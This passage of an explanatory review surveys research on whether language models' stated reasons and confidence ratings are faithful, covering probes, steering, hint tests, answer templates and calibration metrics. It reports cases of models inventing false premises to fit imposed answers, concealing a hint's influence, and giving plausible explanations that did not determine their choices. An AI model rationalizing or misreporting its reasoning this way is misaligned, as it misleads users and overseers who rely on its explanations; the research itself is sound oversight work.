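A probe might detect something that accompanies the coming answer without causing it. To test whether the direction $w$ has any effect, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations at every step while the model wrote, a technique called *steering*. This often reversed answers that had been right, and in every case it was more effective than adding a vector of the same size in an unrelated direction.

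The steered models then defended their new answers. One question was whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi had shot a free throw, which is a basketball shot. Without steering, the model stated a true premise and called the sentence implausible. When the researchers steered it towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases, the model stated true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. Stronger steering made more of the reasoning both false and illogical, which suggests that the steering was also damaging the model's ability to reason.

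The Messi answer shows that a model can invent a fact to fit a conclusion imposed on it, but not how often this happens without interference. Cox and colleagues also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it directly towards "yes" or "no". That would explain the cases in which the answer didn't follow from the reasoning, and they acknowledge that their experiment can't rule it out. When they tried the method on a model with hidden thinking, they could predict some of its answers but rarely change them.

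Even without steering, a model's answer can contradict its written reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a case where the reasoning supports option B and the model answers D. A careful reader can catch that kind of error from the text alone. The error in the basketball player example is harder to catch, because the answer follows from the reasons and a reader has to know that one of them is false.

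### Explaining an answer that someone else supplied

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) combined probes with the hint test in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They asked three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without hints. When a model chose the hinted option, they called its reasoning *motivated* if it had chosen a different option without the hint; otherwise, the model had simply agreed with the hint.

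One of the hints Mirtaheri and Belkin tested closely resembles an answer-first template. The prompt contained a reply, written as if by the model, saying the answer was A, followed by a request to explain the reasoning and give a final answer. This hint produced more motivated reasoning than hints that used an expert's opinion or a label in the prompt's data. A template that requires an answer at both the beginning and the end, such as the one by Qian and colleagues, puts the model in a similar position. In such a template, though, the model chooses the opening answer itself, which Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't test.

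They then removed the cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint, to test whether anything else revealed the motivated ones. They gave GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, the complete reasoning and had it classify whether the hint had determined the answer. Probes on the activations before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5 nano, and probes on the activations at the end did better. When the probes had to pick out motivated cases in advance from all the others, including those where the model would resist the hint, their AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82. That is much better than guessing, but the probes would still produce many false alarms.

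The comparison favours the probes somewhat. The researchers trained them on labelled examples of the same hints, while GPT-5 nano had only a description of the hint, and a more capable reader might have noticed more. Probes can also find information that a model isn't using. At the end of the reasoning, they could usually identify which option the hint favoured, even when the model had rejected that option.

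### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each stage of a model's hidden thinking, they tried to predict its final answer in three ways: with a probe, by interrupting the model and making it answer immediately, and by having another language model read the text so far. They used questions from MMLU, a broad test that relies largely on recall, and harder science questions from GPQA Diamond.

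On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer usually revealed the final choice long before the text did. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what the term "New World Order" meant and went through the four options three times, but the probe had predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence since before the thinking began. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods predicted the final choice at close to chance at first and improved gradually, so the answer seems to have formed while the model was writing.

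Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the reader improved as the text went on. A score of 0 means they improved at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227. The gap between the easier questions (MMLU) and the harder ones (GPQA Diamond) was therefore about twice as large for DeepSeek-R1.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model continues to deliberate in writing although its activations already reveal a confident answer. But a model that checks its first answer and finds nothing wrong would show the same pattern. Another of their examples shows why checking can be worthwhile. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, and the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90%. The model then corrected its mistaken use of Python 2 rules, and both its text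 and the probe switched to another option.

They also tried stopping the model once the probe was confident enough. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence preserved 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. Most of the thinking on those questions therefore made little difference to the score, though it may have corrected occasional mistakes like the one about Python.

Signs of doubt in the text were somewhat informative. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout, and in 4.5% otherwise. But these steps didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't assume that "wait, let me reconsider" marks the point where the model switched answers.

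Even when a model does hidden thinking before it fills in a template's "what" field, the answer may not have come from that thinking. It may well have on a hard question, but on an easy one the model may have been nearly certain before it began thinking, and the hidden thinking and the "why" field may both justify that early choice.

### Late reasons can still be good reasons

A reason written after the answer can still be sound, as in the car wash reply, and it can also be faithful. Suppose a model recognises at once that Messi wouldn't shoot a free throw because he plays football, answers "implausible", and then gives that reason. The model settled on the answer before writing the reason, but the reason is still the real one. Cox and colleagues found some support for this possibility. The directions their probes detected seemed to correspond to general concepts, such as "impossible" for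 the anachronism questions, and not to particular answers. A high probe score therefore shows when the answer became predictable, but doesn't show whether the stated reason is the true one.

Mayne and colleagues avoid the question of timing by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. If a model says that it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, its diagnosis should be more likely to change for a younger patient than for one with different cholesterol. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, covering subjects such as medical diagnosis, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models saw the first case and the answer, and predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, once with its explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

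$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions from 72.5% to 82.05%, which removed about 35% of the errors. Across all 18 models, the reduction ranged from 11% to 37%. This is the best evidence that readers can learn something about how a model decides from a "why" field. For the Qwen 3 models, visible explanations helped the predictors more than the hidden thinking did, perhaps because they were less than a fifth as long and kept to the important factors.

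However, an explanation can be helpful without special insight into the model's workings. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were consistently better, but only slightly. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, where the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit therefore remained when the explanation came from a model that had no access to how the original reached its answer. Some of the benefit came from correcting a bias in the predictors, which predicted that the answer would change more often than it did.

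The researchers also randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, so their results mix the two orders. Hong and Roth (2026) tested the orders separately in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

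| Explanation shown to the predictor | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The same evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Hong and Roth identified the most influential sentence with a program that alters parts of the passage and measures the effect on the model's answer. Quoting that sentence helped the predictor three to five times as much as the reason the model wrote after answering. When another language model turned the same kind of evidence into a more fluent explanation, most of the benefit disappeared.

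Step-by-step reasoning has an advantage partly because it provides more information. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters of the 24.0 points it added for Llama itself. Much of that reasoning must therefore have been about the passage rather than how Llama in particular chose its answers. A short reason for one answer may also be of little use for predicting the answer to a different question about the same passage, so the low scores for reasons written after the answer don't prove that those reasons were unfaithful.

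An explanation can also mislead. In 5% to 15% of the cases that Mayne and colleagues tested, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. The principle is respectable and would have convinced many readers, and only the swapped version showed that it didn't determine the choice.

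## Whether a template makes the stated reasons more faithful

To test whether a template makes stated reasons more faithful, researchers have to vary only the structure. The same model should answer the same questions with and without the template. The free-form answers should be about as long as the filled-in templates, because a longer explanation has more room to mention whatever influenced the answer. The measure also must not give an answer a higher score just for looking structured. Counting phrases such as "according to", as Qian and colleagues did, would favour a template whether or not its reasons were faithful.

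No published study seems to meet all of these conditions. Several come close enough to be informative.

### Splitting a question into separate sessions

An early attempt was Anthropic's *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues had a model split a question into simpler ones and answer those first. For example, to find out whether Mozart could have seen the Eiffel Tower, it would ask when Mozart died and when the tower opened. In the strictest version, the model answered each subquestion in a fresh session and then combined the answers.

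The researchers measured faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it and planting hints. Decomposition scored better than an ordinary chain of thought on these tests but improved accuracy less.

The fresh sessions probably explain the result. A model that sees only "When did Mozart die?" can't slant its reply to support a particular answer to the main question, because it hasn't seen that question. A what/why/how/confidence template doesn't prevent such slanting, since the model writes each field with the question and all earlier fields in view. The result is therefore good evidence for separating the steps, but little evidence for or against labelling them.

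### Training a model to use a template

Sun and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, to use the mathematics template described earlier. The models first learned to imitate about 8,000 solutions in this layout, then practised on 2,000 other problems with the four-part reward. For comparison, the researchers trained "plain" models on free-form solutions, using the same amount of data, and rewarded them only for right answers.

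The main test of faithfulness used a hint that a professor had endorsed a particular answer, in this case the right one. The researchers took the problems a model got wrong without the hint and right with it, and counted how often the model mentioned the hint. The table averages their results over four test sets and includes the original Qwen3 models, which had neither kind of training.

| Model size | Trained on the template | Trained on plain solutions | Original model |
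|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 79% | 65% | 81% |
| 4 billion | 94% | 66% | 75% |
| 8 billion | 93% | 79% | 73% |

The template models mentioned the hint more often than the plain models at every size and on every test set. But the smallest template model mentioned it no more often than the original model, so at that size the gap comes from the plain training, which made the model mention hints less. Results also varied between training runs. In three further runs of the smallest template model, the rate of mentioning the hint on the MATH-500 test set ranged from 72% to 88%, while the plain model's single run gave 71%.

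Sun and colleagues think the "facts" field helps because it makes the model list every premise, including the hint. That would be useful, since a reader could see that the hint was there. But a model can list the professor's remark as a fact without stating that the remark decided its answer, and this distinction made a large difference in Young's study. Some of the models would also have solved the problem on a second attempt without any help, in which case there was no influence to disclose.

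The researchers also used a language model, QwQ-32B, to check whether the derivation followed the earlier fields, and it judged that it did in 89% to 100% of cases. However, the reward for referring to those fields seems to have changed the wording more than the reasoning. On competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter model named its "understanding" field in 11% of its derivations before the reward stage and in 97% afterwards, but it followed that field about equally often, in 99% of cases before and 100% after. Even so, Claude Opus judged that at least 92% of the references drew on the field they named.

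A stronger test was to change the fields. The researchers took problems that a model had solved, multiplied every number in the problem, facts and plan fields by a random factor between 2 and 5, and had the model write the derivation again. On GSM8K, 37% of the smallest model's right answers became wrong. The figure for the largest model was 9.5%, partly because larger models often detected the discrepancy when they reread the problem. The smallest model must therefore have relied on its fields at least some of the time.

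The biggest drop in the same experiment, 50% for the smallest model on graduate-level science, is much less informative. That model scored only 25% on these four-option questions, the score expected from guessing, so it would have lost many of its right answers on any second attempt.

The readability results depend on the judge. QwQ-32B, from the same family as the tested models, chose the smallest template model over the plain one in 72% of comparisons. The paper reports identical percentages for a comparison with the original Qwen3 model, so one of the two is probably a copying error. Claude Opus chose the template in 32% of comparisons and the plain reasoning in 28%, and rated the rest equal. People who compared the largest models preferred the template by 52% to 47%, a difference that chance could easily produce in 240 judgments.

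The template models' confidence scores were also closer to their accuracy. For the largest model on GSM8K, the average gap was 4 percentage points, compared with 71 for the plain model. But the researchers had trained only the template models to give a score, so this difference is weak evidence about the effect of the layout. The reward for accurate confidence doesn't explain the difference either, since removing it from the smallest model's training shrank the gap on three of the four test sets.

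The template brought these gains but lowered scores on hard problems. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the largest template model scored 57% and the plain one 68%.

Because the layout and the rewards changed together, the experiments can't separate their effects. Sun and colleagues also didn't test an untrained model given the template in its prompt, which is how most people use a template.

### The same model with and without fields

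In the main experiments of *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) prompted models, instead of training them, to solve problems in numbered steps, each with "Subgoal", "Reasoning" and "Result" fields. They then repeated much of the analysis without the fields.

Their measure compares what a step appears to rest on with what the model uses to write it. Another language model first reads the solution and marks, for each step, a minimal set of earlier steps that it follows from. The researchers then compute the tested model's probabilities for the words of that step in three situations: with all the earlier steps in view, with only the marked steps, and with none. If $q$ is the question, $h$ all the earlier steps and $s$ the marked ones, then

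$$D_1 = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid q,h)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid q,s)\big), \qquad D_2 = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid q,s)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, summed over the words of the step. $D_1$ is large if steps that supposedly don't matter change what the model writes.

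Suppose a model has written several steps about whether 3,599 is prime, and the only one that supports its answer is 59 × 61 = 3,599. The model gives "No" a probability of 0.95 with all the steps in view, 0.90 with only the supporting step and 0.40 with only the question. If "Yes" gets the remaining probability each time, $D_1$ is about 0.017 and $D_2$ about 0.551, so the unfaithfulness of the answer is about 3%. Averaging over steps in a similar way gives a score for the whole solution. A second measure, inefficiency, is the share of all this dependence that belongs to steps that do not lead to the answer.

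To see whether the score responds to hidden influences, Liu and colleagues told a model that an expert endorsed a certain answer, the same one the model had given before, and instructed it not to mention the endorsement. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics.

| Layout | Answer, no hint | Answer, secret hint | Whole solution, no hint | Whole solution, secret hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
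| With the three fields | 3.1% | 5.0% | 17.7% | 17.2% |
| Without them | 9.2% | 18.5% | 27.8% | 27.0% |

With or without the fields, the hint raised the score for the answer but not for the whole solution. In both layouts, the model also tended to be less sure of answers with higher scores, with a correlation of 0.64 with the fields and 0.48 without. Neither layout showed a clear link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers. The main conclusions therefore don't seem to depend on the fields, at least for the one model and one dataset on which the researchers repeated the analysis. They couldn't repeat a test in which the secret hint was a list of subgoals, because free-form solutions don't state any.

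The table also seems to show that the fields make reasoning more faithful, since all the scores are lower with them. Solution length is unlikely to explain the difference, since solutions were roughly 600 tokens long with the fields and 624 without in one set of runs. The marking model is also an unlikely explanation. On large sets of these problems, the score for a whole solution with the fields was between 17.7% and 20.9% across three marking models. The choice of questions may matter more. On much smaller sets, made up of problems where the model changed its answer after being told that an expert thought it was wrong, the no-hint scores for the whole solution were nearly equal, at 25.7% with the fields and 26.0% without.

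The layout may also lower the score without changing how the model reasons. A "Result" field restates what the step has established, so the next step is easier to predict from the marked steps alone. If the last "Result" already contains the answer, the model only has to copy it. The steps are also defined differently, because the model divides its own solution when it uses the fields, while another language model divides it afterwards when it doesn't. Liu and colleagues didn't set out to compare the layouts and draw no conclusion from the difference in scores.

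The score also can't be used to test the main worry about templates, which is that the steps may not affect the answer. If a model determines the answer from the question alone, its probabilities will be nearly the same with all, some or none of the steps. $D_1$ and $D_2$ are then both close to zero, and their ratio is uninformative.

### What the answer takes from the reasons

A template could make reasons more faithful by making the answer depend on them. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) tested how strong that dependence is and which part of the reasoning matters. They had models reason about questions that require combining facts from several passages, saved the reasoning, and then altered it before asking for a short answer.

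The answers did depend on the reasoning. For Qwen3-4B on one dataset, removing the reasoning changed 45% of the answers, while removing all the passages changed only 24%. But nearly all the benefit came from the last line of the reasoning. In the two models tested this way, keeping only that line lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, while removing only that line lowered it by 3 to 8.5 points. The last line usually states the conclusion, so the models seem mostly to have copied it. When the researchers replaced the right answer in the reasoning with a wrong one, 40% to 64% of previously right answers became wrong, even though the passages were still there.

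If a "why" field ends with its conclusion, the model may take its answer from that conclusion alone. Deleting the field could then change the answer, so the field would pass a deletion test for faithfulness even if its premises had no influence when the model wrote the answer. The premises could still have influenced the conclusion when the model wrote the field.

Li and colleagues also show that deleting the reasoning can't reveal how strongly a model sticks to it when the passage contradicts it. They edited a fact in a passage, such as Jimmy Fallon's birthplace, let the model reason from the edited version, and then restored the original. In one setup, the model wrote its answer directly after the old reasoning, much as it would in a reasons-first template. In the other, it received the old reasoning and the restored passage in a new request. gpt-oss-20b followed the restored passage 24%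 of the time in the first setup and 78% in the second. Yet removing the reasoning when it agreed with the passage lowered accuracy by the same 4.7 points in both.

Instructing Qwen3-14B to verify the reasoning didn't help. It repeated the outdated conclusion in 74% of cases with the instruction and 72% without it. Its answers were only about nine tokens long, too short to include a written check. When it reasoned again from the restored passage, with the old reasoning supplied as possibly outdated notes, it followed the passage 87% of the time. This suggests that a "verified" field at the end of a template is of little use unless the model redoes the reasoning.

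All of this concerns the content and position of the reasoning. Li and colleagues didn't compare reasoning in labelled fields with reasoning in prose.

### One template, different degrees of faithfulness

If the template determined how faithful the stated reasons are, changing something else in the prompt should make little difference. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) kept the template the same and changed the language of the explanation. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, received texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali and filled in fields for a label, evidence quoted from the text, and an explanation. They wrote the explanation in either the language of the text or English, but always quoted the evidence in the original language.

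The researchers measured faithfulness by hiding the quoted words and checking whether the label changed. They measured plausibility by how much the quotations overlapped with those chosen by human annotators. This overlap corresponded fairly well to people's ratings of how convincing an explanation was.

In one task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. When Qwen2.5-7B did this in Hindi and explained its label in Hindi too, hiding the evidence it quoted changed the label 72% of the time. When it explained the label in English, hiding the evidence changed the label 46% of the time. With English explanations, the quoted evidence overlapped slightly more with the evidence humans chose (0.47, up from 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1), and the model's accuracy stayed at 81%. A reader who judged by the quotations would have found the English explanations a little more convincing,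 even though they were less faithful.

In all 24 comparisons across three tasks, hiding the evidence had less effect when the explanations were in English. English explanations increased the overlap with human choices in 16 of the 24, but in only half of the hate speech comparisons, where they sometimes missed the slur that had determined the label.

The evidence for a trade-off is weaker than these counts suggest, because a second measure of faithfulness gave the opposite result. When the models saw only the quoted words, they gave the original label more often in the English condition, again in all 24 comparisons, which researchers usually count as a sign of good evidence. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the two results together point to quotations that summarize well but are not what the model relied on. That is possible, but the results would also fit a text that gives the same information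 twice, so that either passage is enough to support the label.

They also moved the explanation before the evidence in the template. This made no significant difference to the results, and the quotations in the two versions overlapped by 78% on average. But the label came first in both versions, so the test shows only that the order of the supporting fields hardly matters once the model has given its answer.

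### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study appears to test whether stated reasons are more faithful in a what/why/how/confidence template than in equally long free prose, though the experiment wouldn't be especially difficult.

A template could improve faithfulness by changing how the model reaches its answer or by changing how it reports what it did. To test the reporting alone, researchers could take an open-weight model with hidden thinking, let it think about each question once, and have it write several versions of its visible answer from that same thinking. One version would use the template. Another would be free prose of the same length that must also give an answer, a reason, a method and a confidence level. A third could keep the template's layout but use neutral labels such as "Part 1", to show whether words like "why" and "how" have an effect of their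 own. Researchers could then let the model think afresh for each version to see whether the template also changes how it reaches its answer.

Researchers could measure faithfulness by planting hints that favour wrong answers and checking whether the explanations admit the hints' influence. They should run each question several times with and without the hint, to make sure that the hint and not chance changed the answer. A program should remove the labels and line breaks before anyone judges the explanations, because a judge might otherwise favour the template for its tidiness. If about half of the explanations admit the hint, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes around 400 hint-driven answers for each version of the prompt. If the hint changes the answer to one question in ten, that means about 4,000 questions.

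A hint tests only one known influence, so the study would also need a broader measure. Mayne and colleagues' prediction test would work if each version also had their control, an explanation from another model that gave the same answer. Without that control, a template would look more faithful even if it only conveyed more about the subject.

A separate group of readers should rate how convincing each version is, this time with the labels left in. If they rated the templated version more convincing but the template didn't improve the predictions or reveal more hints, the template would be making the reasons more plausible without making them more faithful.

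## What the confidence field measures

The last field of the template holds a number such as "90%". A single answer can't show whether the number is accurate, so researchers measure calibration and discrimination across many answers. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. *Discrimination* is how well the number separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

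### Three scores

Suppose a model marks 100 answers 90%, and 70 of them are right. Its *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far the stated confidence is from the results. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

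Here $n$ is the number of answers and $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$. In the example, all the answers are in one bin, so the error is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In the example, the score is 0.70 × (0.90 − 1)² + 0.30 × (0.90 − 0)² = 0.25. Discrimination is usually measured by *AUROC*, the AUC used for probes above. Here it is the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Every comparison in the example is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

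The table compares this model with two others that also get 70 of 100 answers right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 100 answers | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% for all 100 answers | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 50% for the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

A model that marks every answer 70% is perfectly calibrated here, but a reader with time to check half the answers wouldn't know which half to choose. In the last row, checking the answers marked 50% would find 25 of the 30 mistakes.

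The Brier score reflects both properties. If all the answers in a bin have the same stated confidence and $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy, then

$$\text{Brier} = \bar a(1-\bar a) + \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2 - \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\text{acc}_m-\bar a)^2$$

The first term is 0.21 in all three rows. Overconfidence adds 0.04 in the first row, and separating the stronger answers from the weaker ones subtracts 0.04 in the last. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. A model that gave every right answer 99% and every wrong answer 98% would have a perfect AUROC, but it would mislead anyone who took the 98% literally.

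Real models can also have a low calibration error and almost no discrimination. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training models to state their confidence. With one method, a 30-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of only 0.023 on maths problems but an AUROC of 0.508. The model was right about 83% of the time and probably stated nearly the same confidence for every answer.

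### What the number is computed from

The simplest way for a model to rate its confidence would be to report how probable the tokens of its answer were. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models do this. They showed Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, a trivia question and its earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. A model can't read ahead, so what it computes at the line break doesn't depend on the request.

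The researchers then changed the model's activations at one position at a time. Steering them towards high or low confidence at the line break raised or lowered the rating. The same intervention had no effect at the position from which the model produced the first token of its answer. This suggests that the rating is not a readout of the state that produced the answer, because changing that state should then have changed the rating.

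In another test, they took the activations at the line break from a question the model was unsure about and inserted them into one it was sure about. The confidence rating fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Swapping activations between two questions with similar ratings had much less effect, so the activations at the line break seem to carry information specifically about confidence.

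Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the model from attending to certain parts of the text as it wrote its rating. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. Blocking the line break after the answer changed up to 21%. This suggests that the model evaluates its answer just after writing it and retrieves that evaluation when asked for a rating. The evidence for the retrieval is weaker than for the evaluation, because blocking left most ratings unchanged. With a longer request, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also passed through the many tokens in between. The researchers consider the stored evaluation the main source of the rating but probably not the only one.

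Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But the ratings were worse than the average token probability at identifying right answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

The setting also differs from a what/why/how/confidence template, in which the prompt asks for a rating from the start and the model writes the why and how fields between its answer and the rating. The main tests allowed no reasoning, though most results held for Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers.

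### Standing by an answer and being right

A later experiment suggests the number may also reflect how committed a model is to its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The models didn't know about this choice when they gave their ratings.

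A rating that estimates correctness should predict whether the answer is right about as well as it predicts whether the model sticks to it. Kumaran measured the difference:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{sticks to the answer}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{answer is right}}$$

The average difference was 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, but close to zero for token probabilities. In the four models that answered without hidden thinking, the ratings were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. On one set of hard multiple-choice questions, Gemma 4 31B gave a numerical rating of 100 to more than 98% of its answers, although all four models got less than half of the set right.

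Even if the rating contained only evidence about correctness, it would predict the model's decisions better than it predicts correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, for example, the rating predicts that decision perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. Kumaran therefore subtracted the part of each rating that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stick to its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was right (0.49). If the remainder had contained further evidence about correctness, it should have predicted correctness too.

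The activations of Gemma 4 31B showed the same pattern. A probe at the position just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had read that it would have a choice. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The judgement that the earlier study located just after the answer may therefore be largely about whether to stand by that answer.

Commitment to an answer is somewhat related to correctness, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points. Stated confidence may be the best signal available for models with hidden thinking. It still predicted commitment better than correctness, but it identified right answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. Those probabilities came from a single point in or just after the reasoning, so they may have missed uncertainty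 spread across it.

Changing the prompt can make a model far more willing to answer while barely changing the probability it states. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve leading models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. The models made a prediction 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54% of the time when they also saw a panel of market indicators, but their stated probabilities moved by only about 3 points. These were probabilities that the price would rise, so the result doesn't contradict Kumaran.

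### Asking before or after the answer

The position of the confidence field changes what the number should estimate. If $q$ is the question, $r$ the reasoning, $a$ the answer, and $c$ is 1 when the answer is right, the two estimates that Finlay and colleagues distinguish are

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c=1 \mid q) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c=1 \mid q, r, a)$$

Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. Before an attempt, the most accurate confidence estimate is 60%. Afterwards, the estimate should be higher if the solution checks out and lower if the model ran into a contradiction. If both estimates are accurate, the later ones still average 60% over many attempts. A confidence field at the top of a template is filled in before the attempt, so a user can learn from it whether the model can handle this kind of question, but not whether this particular answer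 is wrong.

A model has more information to go on when it rates its confidence after answering, but it doesn't always use that information well. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) asked models for a numerical confidence rating before and after they answered. The table shows the results for two commercial models.

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
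|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maths | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maths | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Most of the gains are small. Five open-weight models improved in all three subjects, but only by 0.02 to 0.08 in AUROC. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.6 in maths, where its advance estimates were no better than guessing and its later ones were fairly good, though its AUROC fell on logic questions.

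The comparison also changes more than the position, because the earlier prompt told the model to consider the number of steps and what could go wrong, while the later one only asked for a probability. The calibration errors are probably larger than a user would see, because Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total. For example, a model that always states 90% and is right 90% of the time would appear overconfident by 25 points if researchers discarded right answers until only 65% of the remaining answers were right. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it compares right answers with wrong ones whatever their proportions.

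### How wording and layout move the number

The confidence number can change when the request for it is reworded, even if the answer stays the same. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 rate the same 99 trivia answers several times. One prompt paraphrased the original request, and another asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from 100%. The ratings shifted by 4 to 8 points on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed the 80% mark, so a program that showed users only answers above 80% would have shown them for some wordings but not others.

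Some of this may be chance. The researchers couldn't turn off random sampling in Claude's interface, and they don't report how much Claude's ratings changed when they repeated a prompt.

The confidence numbers these models gave along with their answers separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Both are far above the values in Kumaran's study, but the two models made only nine and eight mistakes, so a few different answers could change the scores considerably. The questions were also easier, and the models didn't have to choose from a list of plausible options.

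Part of the difference may come from scoring errors, because a model looks overconfident when a program marks its confident right answers wrong. Meyer and colleagues rechecked every answer that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. Of DeepSeek's 14 apparent mistakes, four were right and one concerned the disputed origin of French fries. But they don't report rechecking the answers marked right, so the audit could only raise the models' measured accuracy.

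The rating also depends on how the answer is worded. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to rate an answer without telling them where it came from. On trivia questions with several accepted forms of the answer, the models rated the standard form 11 points higher than another correct form. They rated a right answer only 6 points higher than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of those pairs they rated the wrong answer higher. They could recognise an absurd answer, giving the answer to a different question only 18% on average. But when they had answered a question wrongly themselves, they rated their own wrong answer about as highly as the right one.

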